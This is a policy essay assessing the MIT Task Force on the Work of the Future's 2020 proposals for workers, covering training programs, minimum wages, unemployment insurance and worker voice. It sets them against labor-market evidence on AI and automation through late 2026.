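# Elisabeth Reynolds's policy proposals for workers in an age of intelligent machines

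## What the Task Force concluded about machines and jobs, and how it has held up

Elisabeth Reynolds studies manufacturing and regional economic development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With the economist David Autor and David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology, she led an MIT task force on how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) change work. In November 2020 the three published policy proposals for American workers. They called for better training, higher minimum wages, broader unemployment insurance, a stronger say for workers in how firms are run, and public support for technology that makes workers more capable. They based these proposals on their reading of the evidence, which was that the United States would keep producing plenty of jobs, that too many of them would be bad, and that new machines would spread slowly enough for the country to prepare.

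Reynolds came to the subject through urban development and manufacturing. She worked on business growth in inner cities at a non-profit, earned a doctorate in urban planning at MIT, and ran its Industrial Performance Center from 2010 to 2021. She then joined the National Economic Council, which coordinates White House economic policy, and advised President Biden on manufacturing and economic development until October 2022, according to *Elisabeth Reynolds*, a staff profile from MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning. She is now Professor of the Practice in that department, according to *Priority Technologies*, an MIT Industrial Liaison Program page about a book she edited.

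### The Task Force and its 2019 report

In the spring of 2018, during a public scare about robots, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, set up the Task Force on the Work of the Future. One widely cited study had projected that machines could soon do nearly half of all jobs in industrialized countries. Autor and Mindell chaired the Task Force, Reynolds was its executive director, and more than 20 faculty members from 12 departments joined, as the three leaders recount in *The Work of the Future* (2020). Reynolds described the Task Force's job as cutting "through some of this hype" in MIT Professional Education's *MIT report examines how to make technology work for society*.

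The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future opened its interim report (2019) by noting that rich countries had seen a decade of job growth, yet in a 2018 Pew survey between 65 and 90 percent of people in advanced economies expected robots and computers to take over many human jobs. The members thought this pessimism was reasonable but misdirected. They expected more openings than workers for the next twenty years, because the population was aging and American labor force growth had dropped from 1.2 percent a year in the decade to 2006 to 0.5 percent in the decade after. But they found too few good careers for people without a degree or strong technical training, so they emphasized job quality, meaning pay, benefits, security, safety and dignity at work, over the number of jobs.

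The interim report also distinguished automation from augmentation, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. In automation, a machine does the worker's task, as when a tollbooth no longer needs a collector. In augmentation, technology makes a worker more capable, as when design software lets an architect try out more building designs in less time. Most tools do both. The software that helps the architect, for example, also replaces the draftsperson. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had coined the term "so-so technologies" for machines that displace workers without raising productivity much. The Task Force's example was the self-checkout kiosk, which shifts the cashier's work to customers, who are less practiced at it.

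In *7 Key Insights From The New MIT Report*, a summary for MIT's business school, Reynolds was more definite about demographics than her colleagues, predicting labor scarcity where they had said the scenario "may seem speculative". She also warned that better skills would not be enough without other reforms, and she emphasized how firms redesign work when they bring in a machine, which she thought often goes better when workers take part. According to MIT News, her 2020 op-ed for Forbes called for better jobs, wider access to training, investment in technologies that augment workers, and new ways for government and business to work together. She qualified her forecast in MIT Sloan's *We Still Have Time to Prevent Doomsday*, saying, "The doomsday scenario is not unfolding—yet."

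### The diagnosis of 2020

The Task Force's final report came out on November 17, 2020. Autor and colleagues began by arguing that technology had never produced a jobless economy, and they gave three reasons. Machines make workers more productive in the tasks that remain, as a nail gun does for a roofer. Higher productivity raises incomes, which people spend on goods and services that other people provide. Technology also creates new occupations, such as wind turbine technician and sommelier, and more than 60 percent of the jobs that Americans did in 2018 had not been invented in 1940. Autor and colleagues also conceded that no economic law guarantees that new work will keep pace with the loss of old work.

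Their long-run evidence is a little less reassuring than the summary suggests. The share of adults in paid work rose over the twentieth century because women entered the labor market. Women's employment rate rose from 18 percent in 1890 to 57 percent in 2015, while men's fell from 86 percent in 1950 to 69 percent. Longer schooling and retirement account for part of the male decline, and the figures don't show that machines caused it. Still, the overall employment rate can rise while the rate for a large group falls. A count of new occupations also doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

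The Task Force also found that manufacturers were adopting robots slowly. A team under the political scientist Suzanne Berger visited 44 American manufacturers, 34 of them small or mid-sized, and was "surprised to find very few robots anywhere". One Ohio company had more than a hundred, and its workforce had more than doubled. The other small and mid-sized firms the team visited in Ohio had bought one robot in total over five years, while those in Massachusetts had bought one and those in Arizona three. Managers said their orders were too small and too varied to justify robots. The robot itself is only about a quarter of the cost, and the rest goes on programming it and fitting it into the production line.

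Reynolds led a study inside a large insurance company. The firm had tried software that carries out routine office steps, and was disappointed because people with the same job title did the job in different ways. AI did succeed in checking the bills of outside law firms, but data scientists, programmers and the auditors themselves had to work together for months to build a model that was 85 percent accurate. The model then saved millions of dollars a year and freed the auditors for harder cases. Across the company, Reynolds and her team found that such software slowed hiring in the departments concerned but did not lead to the layoff of whole teams.

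Autor and colleagues concluded from cases like these that major technologies often take about four decades to go from invention to full adoption. They expected driverless trucks to be in limited use by 2030. They described artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, as a goal that "experts agree is far in the future".

If machines were neither abolishing work nor arriving quickly, something else had to explain why so many workers had done badly. Between 1948 and 1978, output per hour in the United States rose by 108 percent and the compensation of ordinary production workers by 95 percent. Between 1978 and 2016, output per hour rose by another 66 percent, but the median worker's compensation rose by only 9 percent. Autor and colleagues attributed part of the gap to computers and trade, but put particular weight on American institutions.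 Collective bargaining agreements covered 26 percent of workers in 1979 and 12 percent in 2017, and inflation had reduced the real value of the federal minimum wage by about a third since 1979. Workers fared better in other countries that had adopted the same machines. In 2015, low-skill Americans earned 26 percent less per hour than low-skill Canadians and 43 percent less than low-skill Germans, adjusted for prices.

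### What visits and comparisons can show

If Canadian and German employers had the same technology, technology alone cannot explain the American result. It is much harder to say which institution made the difference, because these countries differ from the United States in wage floors, unions, schooling and health insurance all at once. Median pay also trailed productivity in other countries, and by more in Korea and Poland than in the United States. Autor and colleagues read this, I think correctly, as a sign that some common technological pressure was at work.

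The firm visits are good evidence of how companies adopt technology, but weak evidence of how many jobs are lost as a result. More than half of the manufacturers had taken part in an earlier MIT study in 2013, so that part of the sample could not include companies that had since closed because a rival automated. The insurance study covers only one company. None of the smaller firms interviewed for the interim report had replaced workers with new technology, but the timing favored that result, and the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future itself cautioned that a long expansion might not be a fair test.

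### The two premises in late 2026

The remark about general intelligence has held up worst. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects general intelligence within two to three years. Autor and colleagues had also called adapting to entirely novel situations an enormous challenge for AI. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's AI model.

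Ordinary office and technical work gives a more useful measure. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Adoption has been fast by historical standards, if it is measured by how many people use the tools. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. That count doesn't show how far employers have rebuilt their work around the tools, which is the part that took months at Reynolds's insurance company.

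The effect on jobs is smaller and harder to interpret. The most discussed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, a former member of the Task Force, published with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll processor, to follow employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mainly use it to augment their own work.

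This looks much like what Reynolds saw in insurance, where the firm kept its staff and hired fewer newcomers. But other causes are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The study's method controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for one that hits junior programmers in particular.

Other economists found little effect on the labor market as a whole. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish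 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found effects on earnings and hours close to zero. These results do not contradict the payroll study, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are too small a group to move a national average. They also cover only 2025 and earlier, when the tools were much weaker.

More recently, employment has fallen in call centers. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that it was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak worldwide, after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is close to the harm the Task Force described, in which people keep working but in worse jobs.

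People who expect far more than this are mostly reasoning from what AI can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, in November 2026, that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Both dates fall within the four decades that Autor and colleagues thought a major technology needs.

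Much of the disagreement is about whether putting new technology to use will still take as long. Factories took decades to make use of electricity because somebody had to redesign them, and the legal auditors' model took months for a similar reason. AI that can write software and map out a company's procedures may do some of that redesign itself, which no earlier machine could. AI may also weaken the argument that new occupations will provide work for people. People moved into the new work of the twentieth century because machines could not do it, so the record since 1940 is a poor guide if AI can learn new tasks about as fast as the economy creates them.

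Autor still thinks about the question in terms of what work is worth. At an MIT forum in June 2026, he said that he looks at how a technology "changes the scarcity of expertise" (Daniel, 2026, *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*). On this view, augmentation does not guarantee good pay, because a tool that lets many more people do a job can lower the value of the skill involved. At the same event, the computer scientist Daniela Rus, another Task Force member, said that the human role of deciding the next step "remains super important".

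The Task Force's premise that work would not disappear has held so far, but its premise that change would be slow looks much less certain than it did in 2020. The pace of change matters more for policy. Autor and colleagues counted on gradual adoption to let older truck drivers retire while younger people trained for new roles. An associate's degree takes two years, and a new labor law or training system usually takes longer. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, while the Task Force took two and a half years from its commission to its final report. A course for a particular occupation helps only if employers are still hiring beginners when it ends, and payroll records already show a decline for beginners.

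## Training and community colleges

A firm that teaches a worker a widely useful skill may lose that worker to a competitor who pays more, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Autor and colleagues wanted public money to pay for the training that firms don't provide. European countries have handled the problem by placing mild obligations on firms to train workers, or by helping them with the cost, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

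Paul Osterman, an MIT management professor and Task Force member, surveyed 3,673 working adults in January 2020 to measure how much training American employers provide. He reported the results in *Skill Training for Adults* (2020), a brief on which Reynolds gave comments. In the previous year, 56.5 percent had received formal training from their employer. People with less education received less training, and so did Black, Hispanic and Asian workers, even after Osterman allowed for differences in schooling, occupation and industry. Only 4.6 percent had sought out training on their own, not counting online courses. Osterman conceded that there is no standard for how much training is enough, so his survey is better evidence that employers train workers unequally than that they train them too little.

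### What the Task Force asked for

Autor and colleagues called for a significant increase in federal training funds but named no amount. Community colleges would compete for the money with intermediaries, organizations that recruit and support trainees and fit the training to employers' openings. Applicants would have to show that they worked closely with employers, offered help such as coaching and child care, and included learning on the job. They also wanted the government to require and fully fund rigorous evaluations of training programs. They proposed trials of new methods for displaced workers because they thought existing policy had had little success.

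Autor and colleagues proposed a tax credit for employers, modeled on the one for research and development. The credit would cover only training that leads to an externally recognized certification. This restriction makes sense in principle, because a certificate helps a worker take a skill elsewhere, and employers are least willing to pay for portable skills. But American employers mostly ignore certificates, as Autor and colleagues pointed out. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, only 7.4 percent of manufacturers used a formal system of industry credentials when hiring core employees. Unless that changed, the credit could pay for many certificates that did little for the people who earned them.

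Community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and shorter certificates, were central to the plan. The roughly 1,100 colleges enroll nearly 7 million students in courses that count toward a credential, and almost two-thirds of those students attend part-time. Autor and colleagues wrote that fewer than 40 percent of entrants complete a certificate or degree at any institution within six years. Osterman put the figure at 40.8 percent for those who started in 2013, compared with 66.7 percent at public four-year colleges. The Task Force wanted to raise completion rates by having colleges teach remedial reading and math within vocational courses instead of before them, and offer shorter courses with usable credentials on the way to a degree. It also wanted more financial aid over shorter periods, so that adults could study instead of working.

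In a study of six states that Osterman cites, people with an associate's degree earned between $4,640 and $7,160 more than people who had entered college but left without one. The researchers adjusted statistically for differences between students, but the study was not a randomized trial, and people who finish may have steadier lives or better job prospects to begin with. The gain could be smaller for students who would finish only because a college gave them extra help.

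### Project QUEST and later trials

The evidence is stronger for sectoral training programs, which train people for specific jobs in one industry with the help of its employers. The Task Force's main example was Project QUEST in San Antonio, which neighborhood and church leaders founded in 1992. QUEST finds out which jobs local employers need to fill and sends low-income adults to community college full-time to train for them. It helps with tuition and other costs, requires weekly counseling, and provides remedial teaching to those who need it. Participants stay 23 months on average.

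Between 2006 and 2008, researchers randomly assigned 410 people who wanted health care training either to QUEST or to a control group that did not get its services. The participants were 30 years old on average, most were women, and they had earned about $13,000 in the previous year. In the ninth year, the QUEST group earned an average of $34,934, 20 percent more than the control group's $29,208, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for the nine-year follow-up.

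The researchers who evaluated QUEST compared everyone they had assigned to the program, including people who never took part or didn't finish, with everyone in the control group. Autor and colleagues therefore made a mistake in attributing the gain to "graduates of the program". The broader comparison makes the result more impressive, since people who dropped out early probably pulled the average down.

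The gain was still about $6,000 a year in years nine to fourteen, according to Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024), although it was no longer statistically significant in the last two of those years. In CLEAR's *Eleven Year Gains* (2026), reviewers for the Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse rated the trial highly but noted that the researchers had tested many related outcomes without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

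Other trials also found earnings gains. Autor and colleagues reported gains of around 20 percent or more in most evaluations of such programs, and *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) found gains of 12 to 34 percent. Participants earned more because they got into better-paying industries and occupations, not only because more of them had work. But the economist Harry Holzer, who defends these programs in Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?*, notes that they tend to turn away people who cannot read or do math at a ninth- or tenth-grade level.

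The closest thing to a replication of the QUEST trial had less encouraging results. The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA) modeled itself on QUEST and serves low-income adults in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas. Between 2011 and 2014, evaluators randomly assigned 958 applicants to VIDA or a control group, according to Rolston and Walton's *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA)* (2022). After three years, the VIDA group had more credentials but no higher earnings, and Holzer wrote that a gain in earnings would "almost certainly" follow. After six years, VIDA had raised the share of people with longer certificates or degrees by 12 percentage points but still had no detectable effect on earnings, according to Abt Global's *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement Six-Year Impact Report*.

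The VIDA result also weakens the argument for raising completion rates at community colleges, which depends on more credentials leading to better pay. QUEST raised earnings but barely changed the share of people with a degree (19 percent, compared with 18 percent in the control group), though it did increase the number of shorter certificates. The job a course leads to may matter more than the level of the credential, but two trials in different local economies are not enough to establish that.

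San Antonio has tried to do the same thing on a much larger scale. In 2020 its voters approved a sales tax for Ready to Work, a city program that borrows heavily from QUEST and employs it as one of four contractors. The city wanted 80 percent of graduates to have a full-time job paying at least $15 an hour within six months. In October 2024 the San Antonio Report, a local news outlet, put the figure at 59 percent, rising to 77 percent after a year. Even QUEST, with three decades of experience, had trouble when it took on more people, courses and industries at once, and placed 60 percent within six months. Ready to Work has no control group, so these figures don't show how much it raised pay.

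### Displaced workers in mid-career

Much less is known about how to help experienced workers who lose an established job. Autor and colleagues cited an evaluation in which close to 75 percent of participants found jobs, at 75 to 85 percent of their former earnings. The earnings figures closely match what Osterman calls "raw data" from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs because of trade. In 2017, participants in their forties recovered 83.9 percent of their earnings and those in their fifties 75.3 percent. Because there was no comparison group, these figures cannot show whether participants would have earned more or less without retraining.

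Studies with comparison groups disagree about whether the trade program raised earnings. One evaluation that Osterman reviews found that it either did not affect earnings or lowered them. Another compared workers whose applications happened to reach lenient examiners with workers whose applications reached strict ones. It found a substantial gain in earnings over ten years, though the gain had faded by the end. Between 2011 and 2018 the government also gave community colleges nearly $2 billion to retrain displaced workers. The Labor Department's inspector general found that only about 40 percent of participants finished, and that fewer than half of those who finished found work. But a review of 36 of the more rigorous evaluations found that the courses raised employment.

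The main weakness in the Task Force's training plan is that its best evidence comes from low-wage and fairly young people moving up, while AI may displace experienced people who already earn a good salary. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, adds that sectoral programs may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. Training organizations also struggle to predict which occupations will last, so people often retrain from one job that machines can do into another. Many workers with no savings cannot afford to stop earning while they study.

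Osterman argued in 2020 that even if the number of good jobs stays the same, training can open them to people whom employers have overlooked. He also argued that training can make jobs better. JVS, a Boston intermediary, worked with hospitals to train laundry and kitchen staff for better-paid work with patients. The Task Force proposed running trials of training for displaced workers while expanding the models that already worked for others.

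The QUEST trial offers some support for this. The San Antonio Report wrote that people who enrolled at ages 35 to 64 gained nearly $139,000 over fourteen years, compared with $54,000 for participants as a whole. But they were a subgroup of a small trial and already had low incomes, so they may have little in common with a laid-off accountant. Trials are also slow. The QUEST program takes almost two years to complete, and its best-known result took nine years. AI is now improving so quickly that the occupations in a new trial could change a great deal before it produces results.

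In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million courses of federally funded job training between 2012 and 2024, and compared the trainees with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase came from moves into less exposed occupations. However, the trainees had chosen to train, and may have been more determined than the comparison group.

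*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It uses 23 million records of participation in the federal workforce system between 2017 and 2023, and finds that the system rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Hyman and colleagues looked only at occupational training and measured exposure to AI, while the 2026 paper covers participation more broadly and measures how routine a job is. Software development, for example, is not very routine but is highly exposed to AI.

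### Federal money and laws since 2001

The main federal workforce grants fell 39 percent, from $4.62 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $2.82 billion in 2019, according to Autor and colleagues. They do not make clear whether the figures are adjusted for inflation; if not, the real cut was larger. Because the grants also support job centers, less than 30 percent of the money went to training, according to a 2005 estimate cited by Osterman. If that share still held in 2019, less than $850 million went to training. Osterman cites costs of $7,500 to $14,000 per person for high-performing programs, so $850 million would have trained between 60,000 and 113,000 people a year.

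In 2021, the year Reynolds joined the White House staff, President Biden proposed two free years of community college. The Task Force had concentrated on helping students finish and had not asked for free tuition. Democrats dropped the plan while negotiating over the cost of their Build Back Better bill. The version the House passed was closer to what the Task Force wanted, with at least $10 billion for training in industries that needed workers, about half of it for community colleges. Holzer said the training money was included because of the results of the sectoral trials. The Senate never passed the bill.

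Congress passed a narrower measure in July 2025, as part of President Trump's tax and spending law. It extended Pell grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, to short job-training courses. The U.S. Department of Education allowed the new grants starting July 1, 2026. Courses must last at least 8 weeks but less than 15, and run for 150 to 599 hours, according to the *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet*. The law did not include the Task Force's tax credit for employers.

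The Task Force's proposals included short courses with a usable credential, but the new Workforce Pell grants differ a good deal from the programs that did well in trials. QUEST trainees stay for almost two years and get counseling throughout. AIR, a research organization, points out in *Workforce Pell* that students on the new grants will often need other funding for transportation and child care. It also warned that courses might not be ready by July. State governors must approve each program, which must then meet standards for completion, job placement and earnings, according to NAICU's *Accountability in Higher Education Access through Demand-driven Workforce Pell (AHEAD 1.0)*. These standards may keep out the worst providers, but they are weaker than the evaluations the Task Force wanted, because a high placement rate doesn't show how many students would have found work anyway.

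The older workforce grants have survived, but with little growth. For 2026 the president proposed merging a range of programs into a single grant of $2.97 billion, according to the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training funds. Congress kept separate grants for adults, young people and displaced workers. The adult grant was $875.6 million, according to PolicyRisk. That is $10 million less than in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

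In June 2026 a House subcommittee proposed much deeper cuts for 2027. According to Ravnitzky-Silberglied (2026), in *FY27 House Labor-HHS-Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts*, its bill would cut the main state grants by 62 percent and end the programs for adults and young people. ACTE's *Committee Releases FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that the bill would also raise a separate fund for training at community colleges by $10 million, to $75 million. The earlier program to retrain displaced workers at community colleges averaged about $250 million a year.

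## Minimum wages, unemployment insurance and worker voice

Training can help someone into a better job only if an employer is offering one, so the Task Force also made proposals about the jobs themselves. Autor and colleagues wanted a higher federal minimum wage, unemployment insurance that covers more people, and more ways for workers to influence their employers. By December 2026 Congress had not permanently enacted any of the three, though it temporarily widened unemployment insurance during the pandemic.

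### The minimum wage

Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. Autor and colleagues recommended raising it to at least 40 percent of the national median wage (half of workers earn less than the median) and then increasing it in line with prices. States and cities could still set higher minimums. The 40 percent figure appears only in their closing list of recommendations. In the chapter on job quality, they asked for "a reasonable percentage" of the median and said in a note that they were not specifying a number.

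They also did not say whose median they meant, which makes a difference of about $2.50 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a median of $24.51 an hour for all employees in May 2025. Its *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) gives a median of $1,232 a week for full-time workers in the third quarter of 2026, or about $30.80 an hour for a 40-hour week.

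| Hourly minimum | Share of the median for all employees | Share of the full-time median |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 (current federal minimum) | 30% | 24% |
| $9.80 | 40% | 32% |
| $12.32 | 50% | 40% |
| $15.00 | 61% | 49% |

A minimum wage at 40 percent of the median is low by historical standards. In 1968 the minimum was about 61 percent of the median and worth $12.62 in 2026 dollars, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor unions. In 2020, restoring the minimum's 1979 buying power would have taken about $11.15 an hour, while 40 percent of the median was $9.83, even counting only full-time workers.

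A minimum wage that rises with prices keeps its buying power but falls behind other wages when they grow faster than prices. For example, if median pay grows by 1 percent a year after inflation, it will be 22 percent higher after 20 years, and a minimum wage that started at 40 percent of the median will have fallen to about 33 percent of it.

Recent growth has been slower than that. The real median for full-time workers rose about 5 percent between the third quarters of 2017 and 2026, or a little over half a percent a year. At that pace the minimum would still be about 36 percent of the median after 20 years. The real median has fallen slightly since the end of 2020, though it was unusually high that year because many low-paid people had lost their jobs. Price indexing has an advantage if AI lowers ordinary pay, since a minimum tied to the median would then lose buying power too.

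The evidence on jobs is the most disputed part. Autor and colleagues wrote that "well-calibrated" minimum wages have "modest to undetectable" effects on employment, reduce poverty, and particularly help minority workers. One of the studies they cited, by Doruk Cengiz and three co-authors, examined 138 increases in state minimum wages. It found that over five years, the number of jobs lost below each new minimum was roughly offset by the number gained at or just above it. The minimums in the study ranged from 37 to 59 percent of the median wage. The Task Force's proposal of 40 percent is near the bottom of that range, so the evidence supports it better than it supports the more ambitious proposals that followed.

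The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees, arguing that most studies find cuts in jobs or hours, particularly for young and unskilled workers, and that a $17 minimum would have very different effects in San Jose and rural Mississippi. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that a $15 minimum by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Some of the disagreement comes from studying different groups. Teenagers can lose jobs while the total number of low-wage jobs stays the same, if employers who have to pay more hire older people instead. The regional differences are a good reason for a modest national minimum with higher local ones, which the Task Force proposed.

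In 2015 Germany introduced its first general national minimum wage, of 8.50 euros an hour. Christian Dustmann and colleagues, whose study Autor and colleagues cited, found that pay rose without a fall in employment, and that workers moved from less efficient firms to more efficient ones. Some small firms could not cover the higher wages, and Autor and colleagues assumed that consumers paid part of the cost. The German economy was growing, which probably made it easier for workers to change firms.

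A reviewer for the Independent Institute, another free-market think tank, objected that higher minimum wages, wider unemployment insurance and stronger unions all make labor more expensive and so give employers more reason to automate. The reviewer was surprised that the book version of the 2020 report did not discuss this, given that its authors also argued that tax breaks for machines discourage hiring.

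The objection is right that a higher minimum wage encourages automation, but the effect of a 40 percent minimum would probably be small. Fast food and counter workers earned an average of $32,150 a year, or about $15.50 an hour, in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A minimum of $9.80 would leave most of their employers' costs unchanged, so it would do little to encourage automation or raise these workers' pay.

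Newer proposals would set the minimum wage much higher. Zipperer (2026), in *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*, recommends two-thirds of the median wage and estimates that this would raise pay for nearly 40 million workers. Oakford (2026), in *Federal Employment Standards as the Foundation of Economic Security*, proposes the same ratio, which he expects to be $20 an hour by 2030 or $25 by 2038. Both want the minimum to keep rising with the median. But the study of 138 increases included no minimum as high as two-thirds of the median, so its results are weak evidence of how one would affect jobs.

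Congress came closest to acting in March 2021, when the Senate voted 58 to 42 against adding a $15 minimum to a pandemic relief bill. Several bills followed:

- In June 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Peter Welch proposed $15 with increases for inflation, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation to Increase Federal Minimum Wage to $15* (2025). This is the same kind of indexing that the Task Force wanted, from a higher starting point.
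- The Raise the Wage Act of 2025 would reach $17 by 2030 and then follow the median, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. Oakford's figures imply a median of about $30 in 2030, which would make $17 about 57 percent of it.
- The Living Wage for All Act, introduced in April 2026, would require large employers to pay $25 by 2031 and others by 2038, and tie later increases to two-thirds of the median. It had not received a committee hearing by November, according to Hooson (2026), in *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed*.

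Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has said that the minimum wage "needs to be raised", but his party will hold only 54 to 56 Senate seats, according to *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* (Stanton, 2026). Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill would need the support of at least four Republicans, as well as President Trump's signature. Thirty states have set higher minimums of their own, up to $17.13 in Washington. The federal rate still applies in the other 20, including Texas, Georgia and Pennsylvania, and a 40 percent rule would matter mainly there.

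### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays temporary benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. States run it under federal rules and largely decide who qualifies. Autor and colleagues took their reforms from a Task Force brief in which the economists Katharine Abraham, Susan Houseman and Christopher O'Leary proposed four changes.

The Task Force wanted to require every state to let workers qualify for unemployment insurance using their most recent earnings. The usual test covers the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, so someone who starts work in January and loses the job in late June may have no earnings that count. At the start of 2019, 37 states let people who failed this test use a more recent period.

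States would also judge eligibility by hours worked instead of money earned. Someone who works 20 hours a week for 26 weeks at $7.25 an hour earns $3,770. In 2019 that was too little in Indiana, which required at least $4,200. Someone who worked the same hours at $15 an hour earned $7,800, which met the threshold. An hours test would treat the two alike, but it might not help either of them. Washington State, the Task Force's model, requires 680 hours, and both of these workers have only 520. Whether they would benefit depends on the number of hours required, which Autor and colleagues did not specify.

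The third change would let people collect benefits while looking for part-time work of at least 20 hours a week. The fourth would improve benefits for people who lose only some of their work. Benefits typically replace about half of previous earnings, and many states stop paying once a person earns as much as the full benefit. A worker whose pay falls from $400 a week to $200 can therefore receive no benefits.

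Autor and colleagues reported that less than 30 percent of unemployed people had received regular state benefits since 2011, and that in eight states the share had fallen to between 10 and 15 percent. Florida moved its applications online in 2011, in English only, with a 45-question skills test. These figures somewhat exaggerate the system's failure to cover the unemployed, because they count people who quit and people looking for a first job, whom it was never meant to cover. But counting those people does not explain why some states pay benefits to a much smaller share of their unemployed than others.

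Cost explains some of it. Employers have a reason to oppose wider eligibility because they pay for the benefits through payroll taxes, which generally rise when their former workers claim. Houseman and her co-authors complained that some states treat the insurance as "simply a business cost to be minimized". The reforms also seem narrow. Autor and colleagues emphasized that maids, babysitters and drivers for online platforms often have no coverage because they count as self-employed, but the four changes would help only people in jobs that the system already covers. They wrote that there was "no ready solution" to the question of who is truly self-employed. The changes also would not raise the maximum benefit or make it last longer, the improvements that a well-paid professional displaced by AI would be most likely to need.

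Congress briefly went further than the Task Force. In March 2020 it created a temporary program for the self-employed, people seeking part-time work and people with too little work history, and added $600 a week to everyone's benefits. The program was due to end that December, a few weeks after the report came out. Congress extended it twice, with the supplement cut to $300, and let it expire in September 2021. By then about half the states had stopped some or all of the extra payments, often arguing that they discouraged people from working. States then went back to their own eligibility rules.

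In November 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report job losses due to AI. The bill would not pay benefits. Insurance only for job losses due to AI would also require someone to decide what had caused each layoff, as officials had to do for jobs lost to trade. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem, and Autor and colleagues noted that technology is only one of many reasons people lose jobs.

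### Worker voice and the National Labor Relations Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs union organizing in most of the private sector, also impedes works councils, the elected committees through which German employees deal with management whether or not they belong to a union. In the 1930s, many American companies set up committees they controlled to keep independent unions out. Congress responded by forbidding employers to dominate or support any organization that deals with them over pay or working conditions, including a works council that a nonunion company sets up and pays for. Autor and colleagues overstated the ban when they wrote that workers may not create works councils, because it applies to employers. In practice, though, a council can do little without paid time and regular access to managers. The Act does not mention workers on company boards, so it is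 unclear whether giving them seats is legal.

The Act also excludes farm workers and domestic workers, whom Southern members of Congress kept out because most of those workers in the South were Black. Extending the Act to them would not be enough, because its rules assume one employer with many employees, and a house cleaner may have many employers. Extending it could also do some harm. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, which represents farm workers, has persuaded retailers to pay a few cents more per pound of produce to raise wages. If the Act covered those workers, it would be illegal to pressure their employers' customers in this way.

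Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor and Task Force member, and several colleagues surveyed workers. A majority felt they had less influence than they should over pay, job security and how employers apply new technology. About half of nonunion workers said they would join a union if they could, compared with about a third in the 1970s and 1990s. In a follow-up survey, workers favored several kinds of representation, including collective bargaining, advising management, and seats on boards.

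Saying in a survey that you would join a union is much easier than organizing one against your employer's wishes. A study cited by Autor and colleagues found that only 20 percent of unions that filed for an election won a contract, and only 10 percent did where organizers had also filed a charge of unfair labor practices. Illegal tactics by employers may not explain the lower rate, because charges are more likely where employers are already hostile. Still, the surveys and the election record suggest that low union membership is a poor measure of how many workers want a union.

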